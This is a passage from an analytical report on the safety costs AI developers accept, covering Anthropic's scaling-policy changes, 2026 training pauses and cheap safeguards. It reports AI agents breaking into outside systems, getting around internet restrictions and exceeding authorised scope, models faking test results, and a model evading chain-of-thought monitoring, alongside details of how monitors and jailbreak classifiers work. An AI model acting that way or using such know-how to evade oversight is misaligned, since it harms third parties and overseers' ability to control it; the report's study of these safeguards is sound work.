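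Shah thought ten employees could not impose this sort of friction on a company. Anthropic accepted it because its leaders had publicly adopted the goal and an executive was responsible for reaching it. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same robustness without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

The record on protecting model weights is less clear. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security requirement about a week before announcing that its ASL-3 protections were in place. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who had any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't sure it was, because outsiders didn't know how many employees could get such access.

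In his later account of the change, Karnofsky says some people at Anthropic had believed the standard meant stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it meant something easier, and Anthropic probably meets that version even without one of its main security projects, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The company put considerable work into security but dropped the most difficult part of the requirement. If it said only that it "met ASL-3", an outsider would not know which version it had met.

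### Why the pause commitment went

The next levels would have been far more burdensome. People generally understood them to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps equally strong protection against jailbreaks. When Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to pause, potentially for years, or to put so much into security that the effect would be similar, for example by offering models only in very limited settings. RAND says the security needed at the highest level is not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

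Karnofsky did not think Anthropic should pause alone, because he believed some competitors would welcome it. He also doubted that a pause would alarm governments into acting, because there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but still can't convince others that it is high. This happened to Anthropic with its ASL-3 protections, which it switched on in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic had stopped development in the meantime, most people would have seen it as raising a false alarm.

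The commitment also caused problems before anyone invoked it. If Anthropic concluded that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have to do something extremely damaging to itself. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders have to take his word for it. Any rule has this weakness if it lets a developer decide whether a burdensome duty applies.

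His third reason is motivation. The jailbreak goal was difficult but possible, and people worked on it urgently. The goals for the next levels were so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. He compares this to a runner, who will go faster trying to beat their own record than trying to beat the world record. This is why he prefers, as described earlier, to seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain".

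Karnofsky objects to promising a pause in advance, not to ever pausing. He can imagine situations in which stopping alone would be the best way to raise the alarm, and he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk model if the whole industry might agree to stop. Anthropic was willing to annoy customers and impose work on many departments, but not to commit itself to a halt that could last years. The wide gap between what it accepted and what it refused matters most for the strategy of cheap measures. Karnofsky's account says little about burdens in between, such as a two-month delay to each release.

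### Objections to the new policy

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the change at first but later became more favourable. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted much more attention than publishing a report explaining why it went ahead. They are also more hopeful than Karnofsky about what a real pause would have achieved. They think it would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act.

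But they already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and the promise had always included an exception. In the original RSP, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Each version made it easier for Anthropic to avoid the cost of acting alone.

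Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't meet its old standards. It could pause and fall behind, keep its promise to pause but later use the exception, or admit that it would not pause and offer more transparency. They prefer the third, partly because relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk.

Other critics thought this was too lenient on the company. Under the second version, Anthropic could relax its standards only after a competitor had created a similar danger, so that its own models would add little to the risk. Now it can be the first to cross a threshold. These critics expect "others would do it anyway" to become an excuse for almost any release. They also object that Anthropic benefited from people believing the old promise. For example, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had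 publicly rebuked someone for suggesting that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. He has since said that he was describing the limits the policy set, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. Even some of the harshest critics agreed that, since Anthropic was not going to keep the promise, it was right to say so openly and early.

Karnofsky and his critics therefore disagree less about how much Anthropic will sacrifice for safety than about who should bear the consequences of having overstated it. Nearly all of them now expect that a company will not stop for long on its own just because it once said it would. OpenAI has also allowed for this. As revised in April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long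 as it publicly acknowledged the change.

Williams and Freund also named commitments that Anthropic could make unilaterally, which they thought would burden it relatively little. It could guarantee a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the goals in its roadmap, or require the board to approve models above a certain capability. They also complained that the company still largely assesses its own work, since its policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

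Anthropic later partly addressed that complaint. Version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 29 April 2026, allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Earlier that month, the company announced that it had achieved two of its roadmap goals, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to complete an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a security project costs much less than reaching the security level that Anthropic recommends to the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still keeps the industry-wide recommendations in a separate section.

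### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow down because of a policy like the RSP. By the end of September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work.

OpenAI paused some of its development work after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. According to *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), a Reuters report, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported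 that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations during tests too. On 31 August, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

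It is hard to tell how much these pauses cost. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the last pause ended. If it had planned to release the model then anyway, the August pauses had little effect on that product, though they may have delayed later ones.

OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI said it did this because an agent got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), from the Associated Press, connected the pause to earlier incidents and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional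 safeguards.

OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company that withholds a model likely to do things its users never authorised is partly protecting its own sales and avoiding lawsuits, so not all of the lost revenue counts as a safety tax.

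The September pause is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI stopped an important part of its work with no fixed end date and made its return depend on better safeguards. Anthropic had promised something close to this in its old RSP, but decided in February that it could no longer promise it. The pause counts against the claim, which some people might draw from Karnofsky's argument, that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. It doesn't refute his narrower prediction, which was about companies pausing because a policy required it, since OpenAI acted after visible failures of its own systems.

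### A threshold that moves

The table lists the main costs that the two companies have accepted or refused.

| Measure | Cost to the developer | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: computing power for superalignment | 20% of the computing power secured by 2023, over four years | Promised; OpenAI dissolved the team within a year | July 2023 – May 2024 |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 protections against misuse | Work across many departments; blocked customers | Accepted, and kept as a unilateral commitment | May 2025; February 2026 |
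| Anthropic: protecting weights from employees with access to the systems that process them | Unrealistic in the time available, according to Karnofsky | Removed from the ASL-3 standard | May 2025 |
| Anthropic: protecting weights from states | A pause, potentially for years, or very limited deployment, according to Karnofsky | Refused as a unilateral commitment; recommended to the industry | February 2026 |
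| Anthropic: promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Possible loss of its place at the frontier | Withdrawn | February 2026 |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports and roadmap | Staff time; public criticism if it misses its goals | Accepted | February 2026 |
| OpenAI: pause in some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Accepted | August 2026 |
| Anthropic: halt to external hacking tests and pause in higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Accepted | August 2026 |
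| OpenAI: pause in work with tools on its most capable models | No fixed end date | Accepted | September 2026 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned product launch | Shelved | September 2026 |

Until mid-2026, the two companies accepted measures that took staff time and inconvenienced some customers, but backed out of promises that would have taken a large share of their computing power or stopped development. After the incidents, they accepted stops that few people would have predicted from their earlier behaviour. The record therefore does not fit a fixed threshold, and incidents seem to increase the burden a developer will accept, at least for a while.

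One reason may be that the companies' leaders became more worried. Another may be that carrying on became more expensive, because another break-in could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. If the second explanation is right, the companies may be no more willing to make sacrifices for safety than before, and the effect will fade as the incidents recede. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the record, which covers only two companies and incidents within a few months of each other.

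The pauses are also only weak evidence that developers will now accept higher running costs, because those costs continue after public attention fades. Someone choosing measures for ordinary times should assume a budget closer to what Anthropic accepted for ASL-3, and a much smaller one at a company whose leaders are less concerned. More expensive measures are still worth preparing, because a company that has just stopped work after an incident needs to put something in place before it can resume.

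## Measures that are cheap enough to adopt now

Seven measures may be cheap enough for a developer with a small safety budget. The developer can remove dangerous material from training data and avoid rewarding a model for cheating or for hiding its reasoning. It can review records of how its staff use AI models and limit how fast data leaves its systems. It can also publish a description of how its models should behave, report on models that only its staff can use, and give employees a safe way to report breaches.

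There are few public figures on the cost of these measures. Researchers have measured the computing power that filtering needs, and OpenAI has estimated the cost of its monitoring. For the other measures, we can identify the kinds of cost a developer faces but not how large they are.

### Filtering dangerous material from training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. Training it later to refuse dangerous requests leaves that knowledge in its weights. If the developer removes the documents most useful for making biological weapons before pretraining, the model may never learn what they contain.

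O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that people could misuse. The filter kept any training document containing fewer than two of these terms, which about 92% of them did.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reviewed the remaining documents and removed those it scored as dangerous.

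The team preferred removing too much text to removing too little. For most of the training data, it used the blocklist alone, which discarded 8.4% of the documents. It compared the blocklist with the two-stage filter in a shorter final stage of pretraining, where the blocklist discarded 9.4% of the documents and the two-stage filter discarded 5%.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model did. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The percentage should fall as models grow, because the filter processes each document once regardless of the model's size. For a model with ten times as many parameters and the same text, it would be less than 0.1%. However, a frontier developer has more text to check and may want a better classifier. *Enhancing Model Safety through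 Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged sample documents best but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team used a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate.

These figures leave out staff time, for which there are no public estimates, and the value of harmless documents that the filter discards by mistake. Developers have to filter the data before training, so the measure does not help with models they have already trained.

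Most frontier developers do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which cites documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But O'Brien and colleagues found no company that had disclosed precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2025): "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She said that companies keep quiet because of competition and copyright worries. OpenAI did say that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

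Outsiders learn little when a company says only that it filters its data, because companies filter for many reasons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but put off filters aimed at individual harms until future training.

There is good evidence that filtering makes models know less about the subjects filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after pretraining.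 This resistance is particularly useful for open-weight models, since a developer can't control what people do with the weights after publishing them.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in other subjects. Guessing would give 25%, so the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed a third of that margin.

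Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier developers. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, although earlier researchers had worried that a model must know about a danger to refuse to discuss it.

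Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes protein models trained without viral sequences. They did worse on viral proteins but not on others, and restoring the lost ability took more resources in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during pretraining. At one billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone.

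All of these models were far smaller than frontier models. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so success with biology may not carry over to deception, for example. Chen and colleagues suggested filtering out research on how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage work, but did not test this. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to understand a document, so O'Brien and colleagues recommended it as one layer of protection among several.

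Outsiders can easily check an open-weight model by testing what information it contains. With a closed model, they can't tell missing information from a refusal to give it unless the developer provides a version without refusal training. A developer could also publish the share of documents it removed and, as Chen and colleagues did, a comparison of two small models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered.

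### Not rewarding cheating, and not grading written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another model, scores each attempt at a task, and the score determines the reward. If a model gets a high score by tampering with the test or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done, training will make it more likely to cheat or lie. A developer can look for such attempts and remove them from training, or correct the grader so that they no longer score well.

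Many models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. Reading it helps catch misbehaviour because a model that plans to cheat often writes the plan down. But if graders mark down bad plans in the reasoning, the model may learn to carry them out without writing them down. As The Next Web explained in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, leaving the reasoning ungraded gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict relevant features of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone.

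No developer has said what either practice costs. Finding episodes of cheating takes staff time or computing power, and removing them leaves less training material. But customers dislike a coding assistant that fakes its test results, so a developer would want to do some of this anyway. Keeping the reasoning out of grading takes almost no computing power, but the developer gives up an easy way to tidy the reasoning or discourage plans it doesn't like. It also has to check that no grader sees the reasoning by accident.

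In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. These techniques include helping the models that assign rewards to detect unsafe behaviour better, training for honesty, and reducing behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders or oversight.

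Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally graded their models' reasoning during training. OpenAI found its errors by building an automatic detection system and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of what followed. One of the affected OpenAI graders scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the error affected 8% of episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

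OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same through the affected training. The reviewer mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. But the measurements were too coarse to rule out a rare and important effect. The reviewer estimated a perhaps 3% chance that the models had learned not to mention something worrying, such as a wish for power. A better estimate would require knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI does, which is a commercial secret.

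The reviewer also thought campaigners or company staff would be mistaken to focus too much on this rule. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of old ones, which may pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Grading only a model's answers can also change how it reasons. Both effects may matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

A developer can want to preserve monitorability and still lose some of it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had earlier reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much, and its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' lack of control over their own reasoning as a safety advantage. But the trade site Forkast reported that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous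 model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says the model is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers instructed it to. The model card called the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reported that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this kind of monitoring is becoming less effective.

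The model's design may be the cause. Forkast linked the decline to an architecture that does more of its processing in a form people can't read. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less sure that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy it and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would cost far more than a rule about grading if it required companies to give up a more efficient architecture. Developers could also preserve monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. This takes extra computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

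Outsiders can't see what a grader saw, so they have to rely on companies to report mistakes, but they can do more to check the result. OpenAI has published test data and code for measuring monitorability and added scores for several older models to their system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. Other developers could report the same measurements, although some of the tests use private data. A falling score would show that something had gone wrong, even if outsiders didn't know why.

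### Keeping logs of internal AI use and reviewing them

Developers use their own models, including unreleased ones, to write code and run experiments. They can log the instructions, the model's actions and its written reasoning in each session, and have people or other models review the logs afterwards. Shah allowed that this might be an exception to his doubts about the ten employees. The work goes ahead as usual, and most of the extra effort is in reviewing the logs.

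OpenAI's monitoring goes further than this and gives the best indication of how much computing power such measures need. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI said monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot by type of work. The company told The Register that it won't pass the cost on to customers, but did not say how much of its computing it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

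Whether 20% is a small overhead depends on that missing number. If the monitored work takes up a tenth of a company's computing power, the overhead is 2% of the total. A committed company could accept that, but it would use most of the 3% that Greenblatt imagined for ten worried employees. Reviewing one session in ten afterwards might take 0.2%, if the overhead fell in proportion, but would miss most rare incidents. A careless company could run a light check on every log and keep the more intensive review for sessions that look suspicious. Both approaches review sessions afterwards, so neither can stop a harmful action while it is happening.

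Employees may object to a permanent record of their work. Anthropic's Clio system tracks how people use its models while preserving their privacy, which suggests that a company can learn something from logs without letting staff read everything. No published estimate covers the cost of storing logs and protecting their contents.

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its main training runs, so some work with tools was not monitored. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools on models at Sol's level or above. Since 7 August 2026, it has also monitored all use of Astra with tools. It extended monitoring to customers' use of tools when it released Astra.

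Internal use can reveal problems that tests before release miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that none of OpenAI's existing tests had covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. When it repeated some of the settings in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. Because these settings were few and chosen for the earlier misbehavior, we can learn little from them about false alarms or about failures that nobody had noticed.

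Alert counts can also mislead. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. Astra may be, but it is also harder to monitor, and a model that reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

A company could let outsiders judge its monitoring by publishing what share of internal sessions it logs, how many it reviews, how long reviews take and what it has found. An independent assessor could add sessions with known problems to the logs to check whether anyone is reading the logs and how many of those sessions the reviewers catch.

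### Limiting outbound data traffic

Model weights are very large files, so a company can make them slow to copy by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

The restriction uses little computing power, but it takes engineering work to install and creates extra compliance work for staff who have good reasons to move large files, for instance when a partner will offer the model on its own platform. There are no public figures for what either costs.

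OpenAI's wider security work after the Hugging Face incident shows how difficult and disruptive it can be to separate systems late and in a hurry. The company isolated risky work from the internet and required stronger barriers around code written by models. It said this took substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many projects that used Astra were still on hold in mid-August. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the share of chips assigned to models of its class fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to The Next Web. The restriction mainly slowed OpenAI's progress on its most capable model. A limit on outbound traffic is a much smaller project, but it would probably also be easier to install before a crisis.

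In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls Anthropic's limit on outbound traffic, part of its work towards ASL-3 security, "a pretty good bet and reasonable use of energy", but says there is room for debate. He worries that the company put too much effort into a few prominent projects and too little into the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. 80,000 Hours summarised his current view as favouring work against sabotage and backdoors as well as theft. An attacker might, for example, give a model in training a "secret loyalty" to a particular person. Slowing outbound traffic would not prevent that, because the attacker doesn't need to take anything large out of the company.

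No public evidence shows that a limit has stopped a theft. The argument for a limit depends on arithmetic and on the assumption that someone will notice the copying in time. A limit is therefore a sensible, cheap measure for a company that already monitors its networks, but it is a poor substitute for that monitoring.

Companies can't publish the details of their defences without helping attackers, so outsiders have to rely on a trusted tester. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *What AI companies should do*, suggested publishing a summary of such a tester's results with sensitive parts removed. The tester could try to move a large dummy file out of the protected systems and report how long it took someone to raise the alarm.

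### Publishing how a model should behave

A model specification describes what a developer wants its model to do, including whose instructions it should follow when instructions conflict, what it should refuse, and when it should stop and ask. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. Karnofsky counts work on such documents among the useful safety projects that companies are now working on.

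Publishing the principles that a model should follow is probably among the cheapest measures here, because a developer has to write most of them anyway. The people and models that grade a system's answers need to know what a good answer is. Beam's developers, for example, trained a separate version of their model on principles it should follow, then combined that version with the main one. If such principles are already written down, the extra work is editing them, having lawyers check them and answering public criticism. A company that later changes the document may also be accused of breaking a promise, as Anthropic was over its RSP. Nobody seems to have estimated these costs.

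There is no direct evidence that publishing a specification makes a model safer. The argument for publishing one is that it helps people recognise failures. OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, depends on some standard of what the model may do. With a public standard, customers and researchers can make similar judgements, and a company can't easily excuse bad behaviour by saying afterwards that it was intended. A public specification would also make it riskier for executives to train a model to favour their own interests, because an employee who discovered this could point out that it contradicts the specification.

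Anyone with access to a model can test it against its specification. They can write situations that the specification covers, see what the model does and report how often it complies. This works badly if the specification is vague, and outsiders can't test internal models because they don't have access to them.

### Reporting on models used only inside the company

Companies usually publish system cards when they release a model. By then, their staff may have been using the model for months, with the model having access to the company's code and computers. Stein-Perlman quoted an argument that a large share of the danger may come from such internal use, because AI systems that help to develop their successors need access to computing power and model weights. A risk report can cover models used internally, whether or not the company releases them.

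Anthropic now includes internal models in its Risk Reports. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model while access was still limited, and OpenAI says that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. One-off accounts like this are useful, but the company decides when to write them, whereas a regular report has to appear even when the company has nothing it wants to announce.

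Besides creating legal exposure, these reports take staff time and may reveal information to competitors. There are no published estimates of how many hours a report takes. Karnofsky worked on Anthropic's earlier report about its ASL-3 safeguards, and found that even writing everything down meant gathering information from many parts of the company.

He thinks the effort was worthwhile because it left Anthropic with a much better understanding of where its protections were weak. Later, when staff considered changing how a classifier worked or exempting a customer from one, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain this in the next update. That discouraged changes that would have increased risk, without forbidding them. This is one participant's account of one company, but it describes how a report can affect decisions even if few outsiders read it.

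Checking that a report is accurate is harder, but Redwood's review shows how an outside reader can help. The reviewer struggled to assess the main claims in an early draft of OpenAI's post about accidentally graded reasoning because it left out crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. Even so, the reviewer thought the final version would convince only readers who were willing to trust the company to some extent. Someone who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence would need to see much more.

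A developer could make its reports more credible at modest cost by sending drafts to independent reviewers and letting them publish their opinions. Outsiders also need to know which internal models a report leaves out and why, because they could otherwise mistake a model's omission for evidence that it is safe.

### A protected channel for staff

Employees can see problems that are missing from official reports, such as a filter that nobody switched on or a test that managers ignored. A protected channel lets them disclose these problems without fear of losing their jobs. Their reports may go to a senior executive, the board, an outside body or a regulator. The channel is useful only if the developer bans retaliation and its employment contracts don't forbid people to speak.

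A basic internal reporting channel needs very little money and no computing power, but someone has to investigate the reports, including mistaken ones, and lawyers have to decide what employees may disclose. A channel that leads outside the company is a greater burden, because confidential information may leak and the company loses control over how a complaint develops. No one has published an estimate of any of these burdens.

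Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP promised staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. It is difficult to find out how well any company's reporting channel works, and there is little evidence from AI companies about whether such channels reduce risk. The strongest argument for having a channel is that it supports the other measures. Outsiders can't easily check what a company filters, what its graders see or whether anyone reads its logs, but the people who do this work can. If the company is tempted to drop a safeguard quietly, it has to consider that one of them could object.

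Stein-Perlman saw benefits in external whistleblowing but did not confidently recommend that responsible companies adopt it on their own, because he thought some forms were costly and these companies would gain less from it. Careless companies have more to gain from an external channel but are less likely to set one up. Stein-Perlman did want companies to have a good internal process for raising safety concerns, let staff discuss their views on risk in public, and avoid agreements that stop people from criticising the company. These three measures would be a reasonable minimum for a developer that wants to keep costs down.

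Outsiders can read the policy and the standard contract if the company publishes them, and they can ask former employees whether people used the channel. The number of reports is hard to interpret, because zero reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to complain.

### Comparison with two earlier lists

Stein-Perlman's list cites nothing later than 2024. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, November 2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Both predate most of the experiments on filtering and all the incidents of 2026, so they show what informed people thought before that evidence existed.

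The percentages in the table are the shares of experts who agreed that a measure would be effective. A range covers all four kinds of risk, and a single figure covers only one kind, which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

| Measure | Stein-Perlman | Uuk and colleagues, nearest item |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Not mentioned | Data curation: 71% |
| Not rewarding cheating or grading reasoning | Only a general mention of creating a good training signal | None |
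| Reviewing logs of internal use | Recommended, as monitoring and auditing | None specific to internal use |
| Limiting outbound traffic | Listed among less important or more speculative ideas | Advanced information security: 66% |
| Public specification | Not mentioned | None |
| Reports that cover internal models | Recommends risk assessments with outside auditors | Pre-deployment risk assessments: 70–86% |
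| Protected channel for staff | Hesitant about external whistleblowing | Whistleblower protections: 66–75% |

Stein-Perlman was writing for responsible companies, and wanted them to be able to introduce extreme security within about three months if they needed it. His example of a reasonable maximum burden was $10 billion to set up, another $10 billion a year and a 75% slowdown in research, which is far more than a developer with a budget of a few per cent could accept. He also said that demands on less responsible companies should focus more on transparency. That supports starting with the three disclosure measures at a company whose leaders care little about risk, because outsiders can check whether it has published something more easily than they can inspect its training.

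The survey can't show which measures are cheap. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, but a feasible measure can still cause delays or lose customers. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, where people would know most about the practical difficulties. Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it, so a voluntary version may achieve much less.

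A developer might extend the seven measures with the ones the experts favoured. The experts most strongly supported reporting safety incidents and sharing information about security threats, which 70–91% expected to be effective. For outside audits before a model's release, the figure was 62–87%. Audits require access to the model and may delay its launch, so they are hard to fit into a small budget. A developer can report an incident without giving outsiders access or delaying a launch. OpenAI published its account of its long-running model as a blog post, which other developers could use to look for the same failures in their own systems. The biggest drawback of such a report is probably legal exposure.

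## Making an expensive measure cheap: classifiers that block jailbreaks

Of the seven measures, only filtering the training data does much to stop a customer with a working jailbreak from getting help with a weapon. A classifier that screens requests and answers can stop many such customers, but the first effective ones were too expensive for a small safety budget. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to bring that cost down. In January 2025, the first version practical enough to sell increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7%. A year later, Anthropic reported an increase of about 1%.

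Karnofsky discussed the classifiers with 80,000 Hours in July 2025 and claimed that a very small safety tax can bring very large safety benefits. Anthropic had not yet published the cheaper system, so that system's figures are a fair test of his claim.

### How the classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic built the first version:

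1. Staff write a set of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. (It is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) The rules on chemical weapons allow the model to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not to help anyone purify restricted chemicals.
2. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes a large number of questions and answers on both sides of the line.
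3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and combining them with known kinds of jailbreak.
4. The team trains two classifiers on the results, along with ordinary harmless text, so that they learn what to leave alone.

One classifier checks the customer's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Customers can therefore start reading immediately. When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new training examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

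### Strong but unusable, then usable

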